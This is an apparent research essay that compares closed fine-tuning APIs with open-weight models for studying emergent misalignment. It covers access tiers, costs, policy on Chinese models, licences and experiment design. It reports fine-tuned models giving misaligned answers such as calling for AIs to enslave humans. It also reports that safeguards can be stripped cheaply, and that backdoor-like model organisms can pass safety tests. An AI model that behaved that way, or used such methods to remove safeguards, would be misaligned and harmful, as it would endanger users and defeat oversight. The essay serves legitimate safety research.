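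Other researchers can check a good part of the method. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the team links to the training documents on Hugging Face. The paper lists the settings for the open-weight models as rank 32, a peak learning rate of $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$, a batch size of 8 and one epoch, which comes to 1,150 steps for 9,200 documents. Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b and test whether the gap of about 33 points replicates.

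Readers have only the published figures for o3 and some example answers that the researchers describe as cherry-picked, so they can't try a different honesty test or checkpoint. They could test the broader claim by running reinforcement learning on an open-weight model, saving checkpoints, and applying the same method to each. A different result might mean that o3 was unusual, or that the new run was too short to produce the effect.

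The study is more believable because OpenAI published it on its own blog even though it reflects badly on the company's model. It doesn't show how often companies refuse such studies or keep the results private, and the LessWrong post calls for third parties to assess training runs.

### Proposals for tiered access

Several researchers have proposed replacing one-off partnerships with general rules. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, decide who may use which systems. Their proposal builds on earlier ones for "structured access", in which a developer provides a model through a controlled interface and can monitor users or cut them off.

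The proposed model has three tiers. Tier 1 is for learning and contains systems of limited capability, which anyone could use anonymously and whose weights could be public. Tier 2 is for research and development, including safety research, with identity checks and monitoring that become stricter as capability rises. Tier 3 contains the most capable systems. Their weights would not be public, and only vetted organisations could use them, with a record of every use. Auditors would have special access in Tiers 2 and 3.

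A system's tier is the highest that any of four criteria indicates:

$$T = \max\{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S\}$$

The criteria are an AI system's capability ($C$), its autonomy ($A$), the consequences of failure in its domain of use ($D$), and its purpose and safety record ($S$). A moderately capable agent that can acquire resources by itself might score 2 for capability and 3 for autonomy, which would put it in Tier 3.

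Toh and Jain say that permission to modify a model would depend on its tier, but they don't specify the details that matter most for fine-tuning research: whether a vetted researcher could train a Tier 3 model, save checkpoints or read its activations. A researcher who passed every identity check could still be limited to a chat interface.

Selecting researchers is another difficulty, because a developer that makes the choice itself can avoid its likely critics. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, which should help, but a system built around accountable organisations could still exclude students and unaffiliated researchers. Selection also favours projects with predictable results. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment through a service open to ordinary customers, and a committee might not have seen why training a model on insecure code deserved special access.

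Access agreements can also restrict publication. A developer may reasonably want to remove trade secrets or dangerous instructions from a paper, but the power to do so would also let it delay or soften bad news. Toh and Jain do not propose a right to publish. Their requirement to record all use could also let a developer read a researcher's test questions and train its next model to pass them.

The security objection to giving researchers the weights is that each additional copy could be stolen. Developers could avoid making copies by keeping the model on their own hardware and letting approved researchers send in experiments. Tinker and NDIF already do this with open-weight models, and the basic method doesn't require public weights. A developer could offer Tinker's `forward_backward` and `save_state` functions for a closed model, though it would still have to prevent misuse of the trained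 versions and limit how much the outputs help competitors copy the model.

Toh and Jain acknowledge that their system would concentrate powerful AI in fewer hands, that weights can leak, and that developers in some countries would publish their weights anyway. They think dangerous models would still spread more slowly and less often. The system's value to safety researchers would depend on whether Tier 3 access included the kind of work that Apollo and OpenAI did together, which no existing rule guarantees.

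### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Control over training | Inspection | Privacy | Repeatability | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider fine-tuning API | Data and a few settings | Answers, basic metrics and a few checkpoints | Provider stores the data and may review them | Weak: hidden software, and models that shut down | Data, settings and saved answers |
| Privileged access to a closed model | Whatever the developer agrees to | Can include unreleased checkpoints | Developer can see the experiment | Depends on the developer | Results and data, if the developer agrees |
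| Managed training service | Data, loss and schedule, but often LoRA only | Checkpoints at any step; activations after download | Service receives the data | Moderate: the service can change its software and GPUs | Adapter or merged model, if the licence allows |
| Remote access to internals | Little or none | Activations of the models on offer | Host receives prompts and code | Moderate: public weights, but the host runs the software | Code that other users can rerun |
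| Rented GPU | Nearly everything | Weights, activations and gradients | Files are on the cloud company's machine | Good, if the same type of GPU is available | Full weights or adapter, if the licence allows |
| Local training of an open-weight model | Everything after the developer's release | Weights, activations and gradients | Data can stay with the researcher | Best, with deterministic software and good records | Full weights or adapter, if the licence allows |
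| Local training of a fully open model | As above, with a choice of earlier starting points | As above, plus the developer's data and checkpoints | Data can stay with the researcher | Best, and others can also repeat earlier stages of training | The trained model and its full history |

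## What is lost by using open-weight models

Even if local training gives researchers more control, there is a case for using closed models through provider APIs. The best AI models are closed. Most chatbot users also use closed models, so a finding about GPT-4o seems more relevant to them than a finding about a small Llama. An API customer can start a training run in an afternoon without owning a GPU. The strongest open-weight models also come mainly from China, and some American politicians want to keep them out of work done under federal contracts.

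### How far behind open-weight models are

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed model available to the public, and the best American one was 177 days behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated these figures from the Progress Index, a scale on which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tracks models over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up the first day a public closed model reached the same score.

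| Model | Score | First public closed model to match it | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 368 | – | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight, Chinese) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo (open-weight, American) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 |

The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4.

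The size of the gap also depends on the test. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests in its main index, and the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12 (58 against 46). Private test sets or held-out answers now account for 60% of that index. Developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen, so the older tests may have made open-weight models look better than they are. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, puts the lag at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

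However, outside researchers usually can't fine-tune the newest closed models. The newest OpenAI model open to supervised fine-tuning is GPT-4.1, from April 2025, though some of Microsoft's customers can fine-tune GPT-5, from August 2025, with reinforcement learning. According to Raschka's dates, no public closed model reached Ergo's score of 323 until June 9, 2026, 177 days before December 3. Both OpenAI models had been out for months by June 9, so they score below 323, and further below Kimi K3.1 Pro.

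The dates mean that the capability argument favors the best open-weight models over OpenAI's fine-tuning service, though they don't show how large the difference is. The argument still favors closed models for researchers with privileged access to a developer's newest models. It could also favor them for customers of Google or Amazon, if either offers fine-tuning on a closed model released since June.

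But a small lab can't run Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of Artificial Analysis's index, and the best one for a single GPU was 23 points below. Willison (2025) quotes a comparison from August 2025 in which gpt-oss-120b, then the best model for a single H100 GPU, beat OpenAI's o3-mini but not o4-mini. So for a lab with one GPU, the choice between a local model and GPT-4.1 is much closer.

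How much this matters depends on the research question. A less capable model is enough to test whether LoRA training weakens refusals, but studying whether a model sabotages a long programming project requires one that could finish the project.

### Whether findings carry over

Few studies have trained open and closed models on the same data and tested them in the same way. Three of these are enough for a rough count of how often the results agreed.

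| Study and training data | Result in closed models | Open-weight models above 200 billion parameters that agreed | Smaller ones that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein, insecure code | GPT-4o became misaligned | 2 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Costa and Vicente, insecure code | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 became less aligned | 2 of 2 | none tested |
| Fraser and colleagues, harmless instructions | GPT-4o-mini fulfilled fewer unsafe requests | none tested | 0 of 2 |

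Four of 16 comparisons agreed, but all four were among the five that involved a very large model. This count requires both of Schreiber and Goldstein's seeds to show the effect. If one seed is enough, the total rises to seven, including Llama-3.1-70B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Sixteen comparisons is a small sample, and they aren't independent, since Qwen3-235B appears in two of the studies. Costa and Vicente also trained DeepSeek-V3.1 but left it out of their main analysis because its answers had become incoherent. The two disagreements in the study by Fraser and colleagues may come from OpenAI's hidden safeguards rather than any difference between the models.

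Size does seem to matter for insecure code. Across GPT-4o and the 12 open-weight models, Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's number of parameters and how misaligned it became. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval is wide:

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{atanh}(0.67) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{13-3}}\right) \approx 0.19 \text{ to } 0.89$$

One of the 13 sizes is also an estimate. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so Schreiber and Goldstein used an outside figure of 200 billion parameters.

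Schreiber and Goldstein found a second pattern, which supports the case for using closed models. Models that were better aligned before fine-tuning had larger drops in alignment ($r = -0.60$), even after controlling for model size. If a developer's safety training determines how far a model's alignment can fall, a result from a lightly trained open-weight model could understate the damage in a carefully trained closed one. The researchers warn, however, that the pattern may only show that some models react badly to any fine-tuning.

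A group that can't train a model above 200 billion parameters can still study the general effect of emergent misalignment by using different training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice. All 12 open-weight models in their own experiments became misaligned after training on medical data. Results from such data can't confirm or refute the insecure-code result for GPT-4o.

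Researchers know even less about whether remedies carry over. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, other teams had tested each earlier remedy on at most two models. One remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the training data to discourage the model from learning the unwanted behaviour more broadly. It reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1 mini from about 20% to 3%, though targeted prompts could bring much of it back. Outsiders can't test another remedy, concept ablation, on GPT-4.1.

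The relevance argument also assumes that few people use open-weight models, which is no longer true among developers. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and in August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on it were open-weight. In a Mozilla survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones. OpenRouter's figures don't include people who use ChatGPT directly, so closed models may still be far ahead among the general public. But those people don't use a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 either, so a researcher who trains that model has to assume, like one who trains Qwen, that the result carries over to OpenAI's current models.

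### What one run costs

Suppose a researcher wants to train a model on 6,000 coding examples of about 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens in all. A LoRA run takes roughly

$$\text{operations} \approx 4 \times N \times T$$

where $T$ is the number of training tokens and $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and passing the gradients back takes about two more. (Full training takes six, because it also calculates a gradient for every original weight.)

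For Llama-3.1-8B, this comes to $4 \times 8 \times 10^9 \times 3 \times 10^6 \approx 10^{17}$ operations. An H100 can do nearly $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations a second, and at 30% of that speed the calculation takes five to six minutes. The weights take up 16 gigabytes. A rank-32 adapter on all the main matrices adds about 84 million parameters, which take up another 1.3 gigabytes with their gradients and optimiser state, so one 80-gigabyte GPU has more than enough memory.

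DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, so it needs less than five times as much calculation as the small Llama. The difficulty is memory, because the weights take up 1,342 gigabytes at 16 bits and would fill 17 such GPUs before training starts. Three servers with eight GPUs each would leave some room for the rest of the training job.

The table below uses an illustrative rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. The staff times are rough guesses for someone who can program but has never trained a model across several servers.

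| | Llama-3.1-8B on a rented GPU | DeepSeek-V3.1 on rented GPUs | GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 GPU | 24 GPUs | None |
| Rental time, with loading and saving | 1 hour | 4 hours | None |
| Price of one run | $3 | $288 | $3 or somewhat more |
| Staff time for the first run | 1–2 days | 2–4 weeks | Half a day |
| Staff time for each later run | Under an hour | Half a day | A few minutes |

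The API price is scaled down from what Fraser and colleagues paid in June 2025. Code examples would cost more because they are longer than theirs, and a larger OpenAI model would also cost more.

Staff time is the main expense for the very large model. Three weeks at $60 an hour comes to $7,200, or 25 times the GPU rental for one run. After that, the main expense is repeating runs. Five seeds for each of two datasets would cost about $2,900 in rental, against about $30 for the small model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gives a similar figure of "a few thousand dollars in compute" for the related job of removing the safeguards from a leading Chinese model.

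The API's cost advantage is small for an 8-billion-parameter model and large for a first experiment on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. A managed training service removes most of that advantage because its engineers have already done the difficult setup. Lack of skill is still an obstacle for many people. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named high computing costs as a challenge of using open models, 23% the complexity of running them, and 18% the difficulty of fine-tuning or customising them.

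### Chinese models and public money

On November 20, 2026, Republican US House committee chairs John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The announcement of the *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes an inquiry into the models' origin, data and training, and into whether the United States offers good alternatives. The chairs compare the models to the Chinese telecoms equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove.

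*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 recommendations, which include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The recommendations also include an American open-weight initiative and an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product.

These recommendations are not law, and the chairs investigated companies rather than laboratories. If Congress adopted the rule on contracts, its effect on a lab would depend on how the government funds that lab. Universities receive much of their federal research money as grants, which are legally different from contracts. A lab with a defence contract might have to give up Qwen and DeepSeek, even for experiments on how those models fail, unless lawmakers added an exception for research.

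In October, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek technology from the IT systems of federal civilian agencies, according to a statement by the House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). A scientist at one of those agencies would presumably need an exemption to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3.1 on the agency's computers. The ban doesn't appear to cover a university's own computers. Moolenaar's proposed No Adversarial AI Act would extend the ban on federal systems to all models from countries the United States treats as adversaries.

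The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds a great deal of university research, is planning a different kind of rule. Its July 2026 notice, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, would bar a project's leading researchers from using NSF money to collaborate with organisations on US restricted lists, from holding positions with them, and from accepting research support from them. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, is on one of these lists, the Commerce Department's Entity List. Writing a paper with Zhipu's staff would probably break the rule, and accepting free computing time from the company could too. Downloading GLM's published weights doesn't look like collaboration in the ordinary sense, but a cautious university might check with NSF first.

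The policy isn't final. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reported on December 4 that NSF has dropped some of its most controversial proposals for grants, but that research organisations still warn that the limits on partnerships could discourage useful work.

By Raschka's measure, a lab that avoids Chinese models falls another 84 days behind. Research on emergent misalignment loses more, because the two open-weight models that became consistently misaligned after training on insecure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, are both Chinese. Two American models, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B and Amazon's 1.1-trillion-parameter Ergo, are large enough to be good substitutes. Neither was among Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models, so researchers would first have to check whether they show the effect.

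The chairs also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. Running a model locally stops its developer from seeing the data, but it doesn't remove a behaviour that the developer trained into the weights. A secure-code control offers some protection because both copies of the model start with the same hidden flaws, but those flaws could still change how strongly the insecure code affects the model.

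Chinese and American models may also be less independent of each other than they seem. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. Models can inherit misalignment when they train on another model's answers, according to work that Schreiber and Goldstein cite. If DeepSeek models inherited traits from GPT models this way, findings would be more likely to carry over between the two, but agreement between them would be weaker evidence that an effect is general.

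### Licences and undisclosed data

Licences rarely prevent an academic lab from fine-tuning an open-weight model. According to Lambert, DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 use the permissive MIT licence, while Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 use the similar Apache 2.0. Both licences allow people to modify the model and share the result, as long as they keep the licence notice.

Other licences have conditions, mostly for large businesses. Companies that sell access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement once they pass a $20 million revenue threshold, and the GLM-5.3 licence requires a security review of companies above $10 billion. Neither condition will apply to a university, but either might apply to the company that hosts the model for it.

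Usage rules could affect safety researchers more directly. Llama and MiniMax M3 come with acceptable-use policies, and building a deliberately harmful model might violate them. Llama 4's licence also requires "Llama" in the name of any model built from it, so a researcher who publishes a flawed version has to put Meta's brand on it. The terms for the first three generations of Gemma let Google restrict use remotely. Lambert notes that courts haven't tested many of these conditions.

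Future models may come with stricter terms. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that the Chinese government has considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Researchers could keep using the weights they had already downloaded, but they might not get the next generation of models.

Missing information about training data is a weakness of open-weight models, but hardly a reason to prefer closed ones, since OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4.1's training data either. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Researchers who need the data have to use a fully open model, and these are mostly small. The largest model on Lambert's list that its developers pretrained in the open is BLOOM, from 2022. Its 176 billion parameters put it below the size at which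 fine-tuning on insecure code has consistently caused misalignment.

One advantage of older models such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is that they predate the first paper on emergent misalignment. The pretraining data of a model from late 2026 may contain hundreds of pages about the effect, including the test questions and examples of misaligned answers. If fine-tuning on insecure code causes such a model to output claims that AIs should enslave humans, it may partly be imitating that text. Researchers can avoid this problem without using a closed model, because Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 also date from 2024.

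### The risk of publishing flawed models

A researcher who builds a model organism from open weights can publish it for others to study, but can't take it back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI couldn't have done this for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

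The danger of publishing a particular model depends on what it adds to what people can already do:

$$\text{added harm} = (p_1 - p_0) \times h$$

Here $p_1$ is the chance that someone causes harm with a model of this kind if the researcher publishes it, $p_0$ is the chance if the researcher doesn't, and $h$ is the size of the harm. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on insecure code, both $p_1 - p_0$ and $h$ are small. Anyone can recreate the model from public data for a few dollars, so publishing it barely raises the chance of harm, and a small model that expresses hostile opinions can't do much. Thousands of open-weight models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation, according to Casper and colleagues.

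Publishing an adapter that removes safeguards is riskier for the strongest models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks by itself, at about the level of an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would take a few thousand dollars and the skill to train a very large model. A published adapter would spare others the expense and the need for that skill.

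Model organisms can also cause accidents. A model that misbehaves only on certain prompts can pass the usual safety tests. Once it is public, someone may merge the adapter into another model, rename the result and share it without the original warning. Casper and colleagues point out that many people often modify and redistribute the same open-weight model, which makes it hard to tell who introduced a harmful behaviour.

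Researchers can reduce these risks by choosing the weakest base model that shows the effect, putting a warning in the model's name, and giving the weights to a few named groups before deciding whether to release them publicly. For insecure code, using a weaker model makes the effect harder to study, since the models that show it most reliably are also among the most capable.

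## Which research claims each kind of access can support

Whether open-weight models are worth using despite their drawbacks depends on what a researcher wants to claim. Showing that a model can become misaligned requires much less access than explaining why it became misaligned.

### Three problems with closed models

Michaelov and colleagues have worked out which scientific claims a closed model can support. They describe three problems that can undermine a researcher's conclusions.

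A provider can change or retire the model behind a name, so an earlier result may not apply to the model now offered under that name. Michaelov and colleagues think a provider could fix this by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and giving assurances that outsiders can trust. They know of no provider that does all three.

The credit assignment problem is that a closed service's answer comes from a whole system, which may include a hidden system prompt, a filter, a web search or a calculator as well as the language model. If the service gets a long multiplication right, the answer may have come from the calculator. When it refuses a dangerous request, an outsider can't tell whether the model learned to refuse or a filter blocked the request.

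The information restriction problem is that a closed service returns text, while many tests need the probabilities behind the text. In one example, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something to use instead. A model that grasps the situation should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if neither is its first choice. Asking the model which word makes more sense also measures how well it answers questions. Earlier work suggests that asking directly favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, so it could make closed models look better than they are.

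The table gives their verdicts for six research aims.

| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that something can happen | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that people can check, such as a proof | Yes | Yes |
| Measure a model's behaviour | Only if someone solves the versioning problem | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if someone also solves credit assignment | Yes |
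| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if someone solves all three problems | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from the model's internals | No | Sometimes, but it may also take training data or code |

They don't accept a closed model's higher scores as enough reason to choose it, because the same problems affect those scores. They also don't assume open weights guarantee good research. A researcher can still choose bad test questions or test a model on questions that were in its undisclosed training data.

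### How far the verdicts apply to fine-tuning

Michaelov and colleagues define a closed model as a system that takes in text and returns text, such as ChatGPT in a browser. Some of the verdicts on closed models apply less strongly to fine-tuning APIs, because customers can also name a dated version, choose some of the training settings, and see the loss.

The objection to measuring behaviour through a fine-tuning API is weaker while the model is available. A customer can fine-tune a specific version, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, and monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues suggests that OpenAI keeps its models fairly stable. But OpenAI doesn't offer lasting access or a way to verify the version. A score for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 can therefore be a sound measurement, but nobody can repeat it after OpenAI shuts the model down.

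Comparisons become easier to defend when both models come from the same service. Suppose a hidden filter removes a fraction $f$ of all misaligned answers. If two models would give such answers at rates $p_1$ and $p_0$ without the filter, the researcher measures a difference of

$$(1-f)(p_1 - p_0)$$

Suppose two models fine-tuned on different datasets give misaligned answers 20% and 1% of the time, and a filter catches 80% of those answers. The measured rates are then 4% and 0.2%. The difference shrinks from 19 percentage points to 3.8, but the first model still looks worse. A customer can therefore show that one dataset does more harm than another without knowing the true size of the gap. This assumes that the provider treats both datasets alike. If the provider adds safety examples only to datasets that look suspicious, the more harmful dataset could appear to be the less harmful one.

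Comparing a closed model with an open-weight one is already difficult because parts of the closed system that answers prompts are hidden. Fine-tuning makes the comparison harder because some of the training settings are hidden too.

An API customer can get around a little of the information restriction. OpenAI reports the loss on a validation file, which could in principle contain just one chosen answer. If that answer has $T$ tokens, including the two extra tokens that OpenAI counts, and the average loss per token is $\ell$, the model gives it a probability of $e^{-T\ell}$. A researcher could use this to compare the probabilities of "leaves" and "water", and no output filter should affect the result. This would be slow, because OpenAI reports one average for the whole file and each new file needs a new training job.

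A fine-tuning API does not give researchers a model's activations or gradients, so they still cannot explain GPT-4.1's behaviour mechanistically.

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) covers 258 papers that needed a model's weights and 137 that used closed models. In 129 of the closed-model papers, researchers prompted GPT-4 or Claude 3. The other eight, found through a targeted search, used OpenAI's fine-tuning API. Most of the fine-tuning studies on open-weight models couldn't have used that API because they needed other training methods, more control or more data than its 512-megabyte limit allowed. The surveyed papers date from 2024 or earlier, before the first work on emergent misalignment, so API fine-tuning is probably more common in safety research now.

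### Earlier positions and current rules

Some researchers take a stricter position than Michaelov and colleagues. Anna Rogers argued in 2023 that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied", as Willison reports in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*. Rogers proposed that nobody should have to compare their work with a model that isn't open and reasonably reproducible. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) want psychologists to prioritise open models and standardise how they report their use of any model.

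Others would leave more room for closed models. Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024), in *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*, argue that researchers who use these models should explain why. Spirling worries that companies can change their training data or business models at any time, according to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*. Ollion, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The dangers of using proprietary LLMs for research*, discuss merits and limits for social scientists. Miller and colleagues say some researchers may prefer closed models for their capability and convenience.

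In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) recognise that developers have commercial and safety reasons to restrict their models, and ask how outsiders could still get enough access for safety research. The study of o3 by Apollo Research and OpenAI is an example of what such access can achieve.

A blanket objection to closed models seems too strong for fine-tuning research, because Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and other teams then confirmed it in the same model. Requiring researchers to justify their choice of model is more reasonable, and the requirement should apply to open-weight models too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) distinguishes using open-weight models from practising open science. If a researcher fine-tunes Qwen but publishes neither the data nor the adapter, the work is little easier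 to check than a GPT-4.1 study.

Conference rules in 2026 don't ban closed models. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the Association for Computational Linguistics, gives the most direct guidance. It tells reviewers to ask for a comparison with a closed model only if the comparison is directly relevant to the paper's claim. It also tells them to check that authors explain their choice of models, give enough detail for others to repeat the experiments, and don't present results from models of one size as results about language models in general. In a separate checklist, it asks authors to state the version and licence of each model or dataset they use.

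In its guidance on using AI to write papers, the *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) encourages authors who use language models to support their research to choose "ethically-sourced and open models". Two of the policy's other requirements matter more for fine-tuning. Authors have to engage with attempts to replicate their work, which will be hard if their only model was GPT-4.1 and OpenAI has shut it down. Authors who find a new adversarial technique must also give the developer at least 30 days' notice before publishing, and a new way to remove GPT-4.1's safeguards by fine-tuning would probably count as one.

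NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors submitting to its evaluations and datasets track to release their code if their main contribution is a reusable tool. Authors can withhold code for an analytical paper if they justify it, but reviewers must still be able to assess the claims. The conference's general checklist asks authors to match their claims to how far they can expect the results to generalise. NeurIPS has also made its reproducibility challenge an official track for papers already accepted by a partner journal (*MLRC 2026*, 2026). This gives researchers a place to publish a replication if they still have access to the model.

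### Four safety questions

Either kind of access can show that a flaw can occur. For example, a single GPT-4o model that calls for AIs to enslave humans after fine-tuning on insecure code is enough evidence, as long as the original model and a control fine-tuned on harmless data don't do the same. Hidden safeguards don't weaken this evidence much, and an API is often the quickest way to get it. The claim should be only that the flaw appeared in this model, after this training, on this date. If the researcher also wants others to study the flaw, an open-weight model is the better choice.

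To find out whether a deployed product has a flaw, researchers need to test it through the interface its customers use, which for most products means ordinary access to a closed model. It matters less which part of the system caused the flaw, because users are exposed to the whole system, including its filters. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 or an open-weight model is a poor substitute for a current chatbot. But if a company made its product by fine-tuning GPT-4.1, researchers could imitate it closely by using the same API. In either case, the result applies to the product on the day of the test, so researchers have to repeat the test after each update.

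The access researchers need to find what in training causes a flaw depends on the cause they suspect. If it is a feature of the fine-tuning data, an API can be enough, because they can change that feature and train again. Investigating causes inside the model calls for open weights, and investigating causes in pretraining calls for a fully open model. Tagade and colleagues suspected that harmful training makes models misaligned by disrupting their sense of identity. They asked models to pick out their own article summary from a pair, and found that harmful training usually reduced accuracy to about chance. They then trained models on the same task with random labels, to see whether confusing them about their identity would worsen misalignment. Misalignment did worsen in two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. OpenAI's safety evaluation rejected every GPT-4.1 model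 given both the harmful and the random-label training, so the researchers couldn't measure the effect in those models. They see the rejections as a sign of severe misalignment. This is plausible, since the evaluation had accepted their other misaligned GPT-4.1 models, but a rejection doesn't show how much worse these models were or why. Random labels might also harm a model for reasons unrelated to identity, which a researcher with open weights could check by randomising the labels of another task.

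A proposed fix needs testing on several open-weight models, and also on a provider's API if researchers want to recommend it to that provider's customers. Tagade and colleagues took misaligned GPT-4.1 models and trained them further on one of four tasks: correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general knowledge, or recognising their own summaries. All four reduced average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, almost back to the original model's level. In Qwen2.5-32B, correct advice worked best and self-recognition worst. When Qwen received the correct advice before training on risky financial advice, rather than after, it ended up more misaligned than if it had received no correct advice. Tests on GPT-4.1 alone would not have shown these differences. Open weights also let researchers check whether a fix has removed the flaw or only stopped it from appearing in answers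 to the usual questions.

### One experiment on three models

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training on unpopular aesthetic preferences makes models misaligned. Tagade and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B on such preferences, so their data has already passed OpenAI's checks. Microsoft's existing customers could still train GPT-4.1 on this data in early 2027 if it also passes Microsoft's checks.

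The researcher writes two training files with the same questions about taste in the same order, and with answers of similar length and tone. The answers are unpopular in one file and popular in the other, which is the control. Training all three models on each file separately with five seeds takes $3 \times 2 \times 5 = 30$ runs.

The researcher can use the same number of epochs and the same batch size for all three models, but can't match the learning rate because the provider hides GPT-4.1's. Instead, the researcher compares how well the models learned the task, by asking each one new questions about taste and counting how often it gives the kind of answer it was trained on. If GPT-4.1 does so 95% of the time and Qwen only 50%, Qwen has barely learned the task and needs a higher learning rate or more epochs. The researcher should make this adjustment before looking at any misalignment scores,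 to avoid choosing training settings that favor a particular result.

The researcher chooses the misalignment questions, the temperature and the judge before training. An open-weight model is a safer choice of judge than GPT-4o because its weights will still be available in a year. People should also score a sample of the answers, since ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers to check whether authors have validated an automated judge.

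For each model and seed $s$, the result is the difference

$$d_s = U_s - P_s$$

where $U_s$ is the percentage of misaligned answers after training on unpopular tastes and $P_s$ the percentage after popular ones. In the open-weight models, using the same seed for both runs gives them the same data order and starting adapter, which removes some of the noise. It may not do so for GPT-4.1.

If the five differences for Qwen are 14, 3, 9, 12 and 7 points, their average is 9, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 14.3.

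The researcher decides in advance to call a result an effect if the whole interval is above zero, and negligible if the interval includes zero and lies entirely between −5 and 5 points. Any other result is inconclusive and needs more seeds. Qwen's whole interval is above zero, so its result counts as an effect.

| GPT-4.1 | Open-weight models | What the author can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect in both | The data can misalign models from three developers under different recipes. |
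| Effect | Effect in one | The effect isn't limited to closed models, but it depends on the model or the recipe. |
| Effect | Negligible in both | The data misalign GPT-4.1 as the provider trains and serves it. The model or the hidden recipe could be the reason. |
| Negligible | Effect in both | The data can misalign models. GPT-4.1 may resist them, or the provider's safeguards may prevent or hide the damage. |
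| Negligible | Effect in one | The data can misalign at least one model. Ordinary differences between models could explain the rest. |
| Negligible | Negligible in both | The data do little to these three models at these settings, on these questions. |
| Provider blocks the models | Any result | The conclusions cover only the open-weight models. |

The design includes two open-weight models because differing results would be hard to interpret with only one. If GPT-4.1 showed the effect and Qwen didn't, the cause might be the provider's undisclosed fine-tuning method or some other difference between the two models. If Seed-OSS also differed from Qwen, that would show that results can vary between models even when nothing about their fine-tuning is hidden.

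When only GPT-4.1 shows the effect, the researcher can try a range of learning rates on the open-weight models and then try a larger one. If the effect appears at a higher learning rate, the training recipe probably explains the original difference. If it never appears, the cause is more likely to be something about GPT-4.1, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this by training GPT-4.1 with Qwen's recipe.

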